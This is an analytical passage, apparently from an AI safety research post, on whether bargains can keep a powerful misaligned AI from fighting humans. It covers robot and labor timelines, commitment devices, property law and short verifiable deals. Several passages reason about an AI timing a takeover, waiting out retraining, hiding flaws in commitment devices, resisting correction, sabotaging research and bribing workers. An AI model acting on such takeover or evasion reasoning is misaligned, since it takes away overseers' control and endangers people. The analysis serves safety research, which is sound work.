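| Lee, in Cotra and Lee | 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | 50 years; under 10% within 20 |

In January, *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) gave a similar range, calling the milestone plausible within 5 to 10 years. Lee also puts the chance that it never happens at 10–20%. Erdil's date is for full automation, which may include jobs that don't matter to a settlement, such as childcare, because AI does not need anyone to do them.

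Most of the physical forecasts predate METR's report on Anthropic, and faster AI research should bring their dates forward somewhat. Cotra's dates should move more than Lee's, because Lee worries mainly about hardware and the time it takes to build factories.

### How long would labor support a settlement signed now?

A settlement signed in December 2026 would have about five and a half years before production parity by Cotra's dates, eight by the date in the Redwood Research post, 13 or 14 by Erdil's, and 50 by Lee's median. Most of the companies and officials that signed it would probably not last 50 years.

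Labor would not suddenly stop mattering on any of these dates. At parity, human help could still be worth a large share of AI's output. But humans could lose much of their bargaining power earlier, for example if an AI could bribe the few people it needed.

Weighting Cotra's and Lee's views equally gives a little over a 25% chance of self-sufficient AI within ten years, almost all of it from Cotra's view. That is too high for a settlement meant to last ten years to rely only on AI's need for human labor. Ignoring that need would also be strange, since by the same estimate it will probably still matter in 2036.

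The interval between an AI becoming strong enough to win a conflict and machines becoming numerous enough to replace people matters even more. During that interval, human labor may be the AI's main reason not to fight. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. An AI that did so in 2027 would still need millions of workers, and if Cotra is right about production, it would need many of them for about five more years.

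The interval would be shorter if AI's thinking improved slowly and robots improved quickly. In METR's conservative model, AI research does not become almost fully automated until late 2032. If companies had built tens of millions of capable robots by then, an AI that became strong enough to win might hardly need people. Slow progress in AI research is usually good for safety, but if robots kept advancing, AI's dependence on human labor would protect people less.

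These dates also affect whether an AI that disliked its settlement would wait to act against it until it needed people less. If the AI had a 10% chance each year of being retrained or replaced, it would have about a 56% chance of surviving for five and a half years, a 24% chance of lasting until 2040, and a 0.5% chance of lasting 50 years. Waiting could therefore be reasonable on Cotra's timeline. On Lee's, the AI would almost certainly be retrained or replaced first, so unless it expected its successors to share its goals, it would have more reason either to accept a settlement for good or to act early.

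### What to measure each year

Five or ten years is long enough for evidence to accumulate, and we should be able to tell some of these paths apart by the end of 2028. By then, the number of humanoids in factories and warehouses would grow from about 10,000 to 160,000 if it doubled every six months, to 40,000 if it doubled every year, and to under 13,000 if it doubled every six years. Total shipments are less informative while most humanoids go to entertainment and research.

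If robotics improved rapidly but companies still bought few humanoids, Lee would take it as a sign that people would keep an essential role. If humanoids took over a growing share of jobs, he thinks that share could reach 100% after a decade or so. Cotra puts less weight on humanoids and would watch whether machines of any kind took over more of AI production each year. She would forecast later dates if general-purpose robot control stopped improving.

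Output of precision reducers should give earlier warning, because manufacturers have to order parts before they can build robots. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans. They think it could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surged. New reducer factories on that scale would suggest that companies expected useful robots soon, whatever their public demonstrations looked like.

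Faster growth in electricity generation is a later sign. If generation doubled in four years, as in Binder's transition, it would grow by about 19% a year. Growth of a few percent a year would mean that his boom had not started, though AI could still become independent of human labor on a much smaller scale.

*A 2032 Takeoff Story* describes a slower scenario, in which household robots become about as reliable and widespread between 2028 and 2030 as Waymo's cars were in 2025, and AI makes up around 1% of the economy. By 2030–2032, AI's share is about 10% and unemployment is 7–8%. If robots are still at the household trial stage in 2030, Cotra's mid-2032 date will look too early.

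Job numbers could be a misleading indicator of how much AI still depends on people. If Forethought and Binder are right that manual work would boom first, rising factory employment would fit either the fast or the slow path. A better measure would be the number of people AI needs per unit of computing power, counted separately for each essential site. That would show whether people were still doing the work because machines couldn't, or only because expansion had created more of it.

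The most direct measure would be how long a chip factory, power station or data center can run with nobody in it, and what fails first. Operators would have to test this deliberately. A data center could lock out its technicians for a month at fairly low cost, but a failed trial in a chip factory would cost far more.

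## Can a settlement be made to last after the AI no longer needs people?

In the bargaining model, humans can keep at most 1 − w + c_A of what is in dispute, where w is the share AI would expect to win in a conflict and c_A is what it would lose by fighting. Once machines can do all the work AI needs, the labor part of c_A is zero, and something other than AI's need for workers has to sustain the settlement. People could try to keep AI dependent on them, or use their leverage while they still have it to get protection that will last after the leverage is gone.

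Partnerships between very unequal parties often end when the stronger one no longer needs the weaker. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* gives two examples. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria, which nearly all complex cells rely on, after it acquired a substitute for their function. The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Unlike horses, people can bargain before they are no longer needed.

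### Keeping essential work in human hands

Governments could keep c_A high by reserving an essential task for people, such as servicing chip-making machines. This would barely limit growth at first, since in Binder's example an economy that leaves one task in 20 to people can still grow 20-fold. But after doubling every year for ten years, an economy without the rule would be about 1,000 times its original size, while one with the rule would have stalled at about 20 times. The temptation to drop the rule would therefore keep growing as a settlement came to depend on the rule.

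Binder doubts that any such ban would hold. If one US state banned the robots, companies would build in the next one. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the machines. Military competition adds to the temptation to build them, because a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production, including of weapons.

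A narrow rule might be easier to enforce. Binder's argument is about robots in general, which many countries could build. A settlement needs only one essential task that only people can do, such as servicing ASML's EUV machines. A government that wanted to automate that work would have to get ASML's help or copy its machines. This might delay automation by years, though a very capable AI could eventually find another way to make chips.

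The rule would also have to limit what machines can do. A law that reserved the job for people but allowed capable robots to exist would protect wages, but an AI at war with humanity would ignore it and use the robots. To keep the AI's independence, θ, low, governments would have to stop anyone from building robots or training an AI that could service the machines. Samsung's data platform, which gathers maintenance know-how from dozens of suppliers, is a step in the opposite direction.

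Inspectors could partly check whether an AI still needs people. They could count robots and track sales of precision reducers, the gears used in robot joints, but they couldn't see everything an AI had learned, so limits on hardware would be easier to enforce than limits on knowledge. They might lock the technicians out of a factory to find out whether it kept running, but an AI that wanted to look dependent could let it stop.

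Whoever controlled the reserved work would have most of the leverage, and everyone else would depend on how that group treated them. For this reason, Mohseni recommends treating control of computing as a question of who benefits as well as of safety. Spreading the work across many countries would make it harder for an AI to bribe or threaten enough people, but groups that could all do the same job might undercut each other. A single licensing body could prevent that, but it would then hold the power itself.

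Goldstein instead proposes capping AI's abilities by slowing their growth and limiting the use of AI to improve AI. This would mainly slow the rise in the AI's chance of winning, w, and so make a preventive war less likely. The cap would do less to preserve c_A, because companies could still use a capped AI to run more and more robots. It would also be hard to introduce now. Binder notes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, so the companies would have to give up something they already rely on.

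### Promises that later systems inherit

Humans would have much less reason to halt automation or start a preventive war if an AI could make a binding promise about its future demands. Mohseni recommends building devices that commit AI to future terms, and doing so while humans can still halt its development. The two sides have to bargain over those terms, so humans will get worse ones if they wait until the AI has more bargaining power.

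In the earlier example, where w is 0.8, the AI gets 0.625 if the sides sign when c_A is 0.5 and split the gains from peace equally. Once c_A has fallen to 0.05, war will be worth 0.75 to the AI, so the device would have to reduce that value by at least 0.125 to keep the AI to its promise.

In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein mention one possible device, a "dead hand" that would destroy resources the AI valued if it took over. The name comes from a Russian system that could launch nuclear weapons even if the country's leaders were gone. In their example, the device would have to destroy about 16% of what a victorious AI would take. Mohseni also recommends preserving some ability to make AI worse off.

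A dead hand could go off by accident, and it would probably destroy things that people needed too. It would also deter less as the economy grew. After the economy doubled three times, a device that once threatened 16% of the AI's winnings would threaten only 2%, unless people kept extending it to new factories and data centers.

Mohseni objects that any commitment device must bind a party that may later be able to find a way around the enforcement. An AI could spend years of peace looking for a flaw. But without a binding promise from the AI, humans might halt its development, so it has a reason to help design a device that works. It would also have a reason to leave a hidden flaw, and humans might need an equally capable AI to find it.

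The AI that agrees to a settlement will probably not be the one that has to keep it, because developers replace their models often. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Chalmers Reply #2*, suggests contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to preserve specific loyalties. He considers this far easier and safer than trying to prove that AI systems will always have certain values. Under such a contract, each system would be rewarded for keeping the settlement and passing it on. If each handover succeeded 95% of the time, the settlement would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten of them. At 99%, the chance would be about 90%.

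Someone would also have to enforce these contracts. Once AI no longer needs human labor, people may have only their property to pay for enforcement with, and that property would already have to be safe.

### Would the law still protect human property?

Hanson expects that a settlement could last after AIs no longer need people. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares living among vastly superior AIs to retiring in a foreign country. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they should care more about whether the locals respect property than about whether the locals share their values. If AIs used the same law among themselves as they used with people, he argues, even a modest human income could buy a comfortable life because the economy would be so rich. In the bargaining model, this shared law adds to c_A even if AIs don't need human labor, because other AIs would punish an AI that robbed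 people.

Salib and Goldstein make a more modest claim for the law, and they set aside the most powerful AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans". Their model of repeated trade also assumes that nobody knows when the trade will end. If both sides knew the date on which human labor would become worthless, both would attack at the last trade before it, because that trade would be worth 3 to each side and a successful attack 5,000. Expecting this, each would do better to attack one trade earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier trade, so both would attack at the start. Uncertainty about the date therefore helps to keep the peace, and more accurate forecasts could weaken that peace.

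Some evidence suggests that peace can outlast the conditions that produced it. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. Habits and institutions that form around trade may last for generations. But neither community in those cities came to outmatch the other as completely as an AI might outmatch people.

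Hanson also argues that AIs would obey a law that protects the weak. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he points out that many groups could seize power if they coordinated, but they rarely try. If short people killed all the tall people tonight, blond people might be next, and some of the short people's best friends are tall. Similarly, guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that if AIs expropriated humans, each AI would have to wonder whether it might be next. His example is Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could take it by changing the constitution or winning a civil war, but they don't.

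Alaska's wealth may be safe from seizure partly because it is less than 1% of the American total. Humans now own nearly all the world's land, mines and power stations, so an AI coalition would gain far more by taking their property. AIs could also agree to rob only humans, and that rule would be clear enough to reassure every AI that it would not be next.

History supports both sides. Salib and Goldstein describe how the Portuguese Inquisition targeted the wealthiest Jewish merchants to extort money from them. As guive's argument would predict, this hurt trade well beyond the victims. Foreign merchants could not recover their loans from people in prison, so they became reluctant to do business in Portugal. The Inquisition continued anyway, because it kept the assets it seized while others bore much of the cost.

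The law argument also needs several AIs that check each other. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes ways this could fail. One AI might use a head start to take control of the world, or several might jointly build a successor to pursue a combination of their goals. It treats whether a single AI will dominate as a hard question, which seems fair, but a settlement that relied on law would work only if none did.

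Even with many AIs, someone has to enforce the settlement. Mohseni considers AI variants that multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. If law-abiding AIs leave 10% of resources to humans, variants that leave nothing will spread unless they lose at least 10% in penalties on average. If monitors catch half of the offenders and confiscate 30% of their resources, the average penalty is 15%, which is enough. But if the monitors come from the same population of AIs, some of them will be offenders too. In this example, enforcement collapses once a third of the population has stopped complying.

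Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they monitor. People are the obvious candidates, but they may not understand what they are checking. If another kind of AI enforces the law instead, people's safety depends on that AI's goals.

Goldstein also suggests that giving AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, might help by creating a clear border for both sides to respect. Without territory, AIs may have no cities or civilians that humans could spare in return for similar restraint. But Hanson observes that violence is more common between groups separated by geography and culture. An AI state with its own mines and factories would also be closer to self-sufficiency.

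Goldstein also proposes making AIs citizens of democracies, which rarely fight one another. This would keep them integrated with people, but an AI that can copy itself could multiply its votes. Hanson himself warns that newcomers who can vote might overturn the laws that people depend on.

### AIs that are easy to satisfy

How much an AI gains from war depends on its goals, so people could keep a large share of resources even from a strong AI if it did not want much. Suppose c_A is 0 and the loser of a war gets nothing. An AI that values every extra unit of resources equally will demand 80% of them if it has an 80% chance of winning. Suppose instead that the AI can do everything it wants with 10% of resources and has no use for more. War gives it an 80% chance of getting that 10%, while a settlement can give it the 10% for certain. The AI would then have no reason to fight, and humans could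 keep the other 90%.

An AI could also settle for less because it dislikes risk. If its satisfaction grows with the square root of its resources, having a quarter of all resources makes it half as satisfied as having everything. For a much more cautious AI, satisfaction might grow with the tenth root, so about 0.1% of resources would make it half as satisfied. The table shows the smallest guaranteed share that each AI would accept instead of war.

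| What the AI wants | w = 0.8 | w = 0.98 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever more, with no dislike of risk | 80% | 98% | 100% |
| Ever more, with some dislike of risk (square root) | 64% | 96% | 100% |
| Ever more, with a strong dislike of risk (tenth root) | 11% | 82% | 100% |
| Only 10% of resources | 8% | 9.8% | 10% |

An AI's dislike of risk protects people only while the AI might lose a conflict with them. An AI with modest goals is safer, because it would gain nothing by taking more than it needed, even if it were certain to win.

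However, the settlement has to be more reliable than war. If the AI with modest goals thinks there is a 5% chance that humans will later take back its 10%, peace gives it a 95% chance of getting what it wants. If it had a 98% chance of winning a war, it would do better to fight, and it might also seize far more than it needed as insurance. The risk of broken promises could therefore matter more to an AI with modest goals than the size of its share, and people would have to be very trustworthy to keep the peace with it.

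It is also unclear how to produce such an AI. If developers could reliably choose an AI's goals, they could give it better ones and would not need a settlement. But many different goals are modest, so giving an AI modest goals may be easier than fully aligning it. Mohseni lists ways to make AI goals satiable among the tools people should develop while they still have leverage. AIs with modest goals would be at a competitive disadvantage, since variants with more ambitious goals would accumulate resources faster unless someone stopped them.

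### Would an independent AI leave people alone?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, doubts that no longer needing people would make AIs more dangerous. In the discussion of his post *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he argues that as people lose influence, AIs will find it easier to harm them but will have less reason to. Hunter-gatherers, for example, almost never interfere with anyone's plans in a modern city. If hunter-gatherers controlled the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

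Barnett considers the objection that AIs could harm humans without hostility, as people harm wild animals by clearing forests and building roads. He thinks humans would do better than animals because humans can negotiate and make agreements. AIs might also support norms that protect weaker agents, since each of them could one day be weaker than its successors. And people might keep up by uploading their minds to computers or improving themselves in other ways.

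The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replies that AIs would still want what people own. Over time, war would become less damaging to them, and they would gain less from keeping people alive. He thinks the bargain could end with AIs offering humans a painless death in exchange for not resisting. Both sides would technically prefer this to war, so the bargaining model does not rule it out. Byrnes also thinks most people follow norms because they want to fit in, and that AIs without that motive would follow only rules that someone backed with force. Barnett answers that the economy would grow enough that people could still retire comfortably.

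They disagree mainly about whether the gain from robbing people would shrink faster than the losses from fighting them. Suppose an AI is certain to win a war but would lose 2% of all resources in fighting it. If humans own 1% of all resources, the AI does better to leave them alone. If they own 50%, it gains far more than it loses. Barnett's argument is therefore weakest when AI first becomes independent, because people may still own most of the land and power stations then. The comparison with hunter-gatherers is troubling for the same reason, since they lost most of their land before they became irrelevant to everyone else.

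Mohseni agrees with Barnett that people would lose nothing if an AI could get everything it wanted without touching what they have. But an AI could harm them without attacking, for instance by outbidding them for land and energy. Mohseni also argues that an AI with modest goals might resist correction, since people who can change its goals can stop it from achieving them.

In his model, people who value control over AI as much as consumption can do well only if the AI gives enough weight to human welfare. The better oversight works, the more weight the AI has to give to human welfare to accept it. For an AI that would otherwise achieve its goal completely, the weight has to be at least 0.5 if people's attempts to correct its goal would succeed half the time, and at least 0.67 if they would always succeed.

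### How much would an AI have to care?

An AI with unlimited goals that doesn't need people or fear them will leave them resources only if it cares about their welfare. Mohseni calculates how much. The AI gives human welfare a weight α and its own goal a weight 1 − α, so α = 1 is perfect alignment. Each unit of resources produces κ units of its goal. Leaving humans x_h, the share that makes them as well off as before AI, costs it κx_h units. Human welfare before AI, b_H, is about 0.63 in his model. The AI comes out ahead only if αb_H is greater than (1 − α)κx_h, so α has to be above:

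κx_h / (κx_h + b_H)

This minimum applies however the two sides bargain. An AI with all the bargaining power has to care more than this, because it gives humans resources only as long as it values the last unit more in their hands than in its own. The table shows both requirements if humans need 20% of resources.

| AI capability, κ | Minimum weight on human welfare | Weight required if the AI has all the bargaining power |
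|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

The numbers depend on the units used to measure human welfare and the AI's goal, so only the trend means much. As capability rises, the AI gives up more and more of its goal by leaving people the same 20%, and the required weight approaches 1.

Growth could stop that trend. If resources in human hands become more productive as fast as the AI becomes more capable, people need a shrinking share. Starting from the second row, the minimum weight would then stay at 0.76 however capable the AI becomes. Growth might not stop the trend if people need a fixed amount of land and energy.

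The AI would also have to value human welfare itself. Training might instead teach it to value an imperfect measurement of welfare, such as reported satisfaction. By Mohseni's formula, an AI that gives a weight of 0.9 to a measurement half as sensitive as true welfare behaves as if it gave true welfare a weight of about 0.82. That would meet the minimum for an AI with a capability of 10, but not for one with all the bargaining power.

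One caring AI among many would not be enough either, since each AI would prefer that others provided for people's welfare, and those that gave less would grow faster. Mohseni concludes that trade and bargaining can give people time to align AI but cannot replace alignment. This seems right for AIs with unlimited goals and nothing to lose. An AI that cared about people as much as the lower rows require would probably treat them well without a settlement.

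### Deals that finish before the shift

A short deal avoids many of these problems, because neither side has to trust the other after machines take over the work. Redwood Research's proposal for early AIs would keep most of the payment in escrow until people could check what the AI had done, which might take years. In a shorter version, the two sides would exchange things they could check immediately. For example, an AI could reveal a security hole it had left in some code, and the company could at once give it computing time for a project of its choice.

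Mutual distrust can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides, even when neither intends to cheat. Suppose some work is worth $10 million to a company if the AI does it honestly, and the AI would do it for $2 million if it were sure of being paid. If the company thinks the work has only a 50% chance of being honest, it will offer at most $5 million. If the AI thinks it has only a 20% chance of being paid, it will ask for $10 million, and they can't agree. Paying in advance lowers the AI's price to $2 million, so they can agree even if the company still doubts the work. Choosing work that the company can verify immediately would remove those doubts too.

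The AI also has to believe that the offer is real, and not another test or a false belief that developers have trained into it. An AI that does AI research would know a lot about how hard such deceptions are, so a company could try to offer evidence that would cost more to fake than the deal would cost to honor. Such evidence will be harder to provide if developers get better at deceiving their models, and they have a reason to, because convincing simulations are useful for safety tests.

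Short deals are also easier for the people involved. A company can hand over computing time today, but it cannot promise what future governments will do or commit humanity's resources for centuries. Short deals don't require the AI to have stable goals either. Some AI systems behave as if they had different goals in different situations, so a promise by one copy may not bind the others, but one copy can complete a short deal in a single conversation, for example by revealing a security hole.

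The most valuable things an AI could offer are harder to buy this way. People cannot verify that an AI will never attempt a takeover, because it could give up one route while keeping another secret. Research is easier to verify, but subtle sabotage might still take years to find. A company could instead pay an AI for a month of its best work, train another system on that work and then retire the first. The price would be higher, since the AI would be helping to make itself obsolete.

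Paying the AI in money or computing power that it can invest is dangerous because it could make the AI stronger later, whereas funding a project that uses up the resources immediately would not. But an AI that cares mainly about the long term may want resources it can invest.

The opportunity to make a deal could also be brief. While a company can fully control an AI, it has little reason to pay for its cooperation. Once the AI has a good chance of winning a conflict, it will probably want more than the company can offer. If AI moves from the first stage to the second in a single generation of models, there may be no time to make a deal. Companies would therefore have to prepare offers and a means of payment before they knew whether they had a misaligned AI.

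A short deal protects people in the long run only if it gives them something that stays useful after it ends. The AI could provide evidence of misalignment that persuades governments to slow automation, or do honest research that helps developers make later AIs that care about people or want little. If a deal secured only a year of good behavior, people would then face a stronger AI and have less to offer it.
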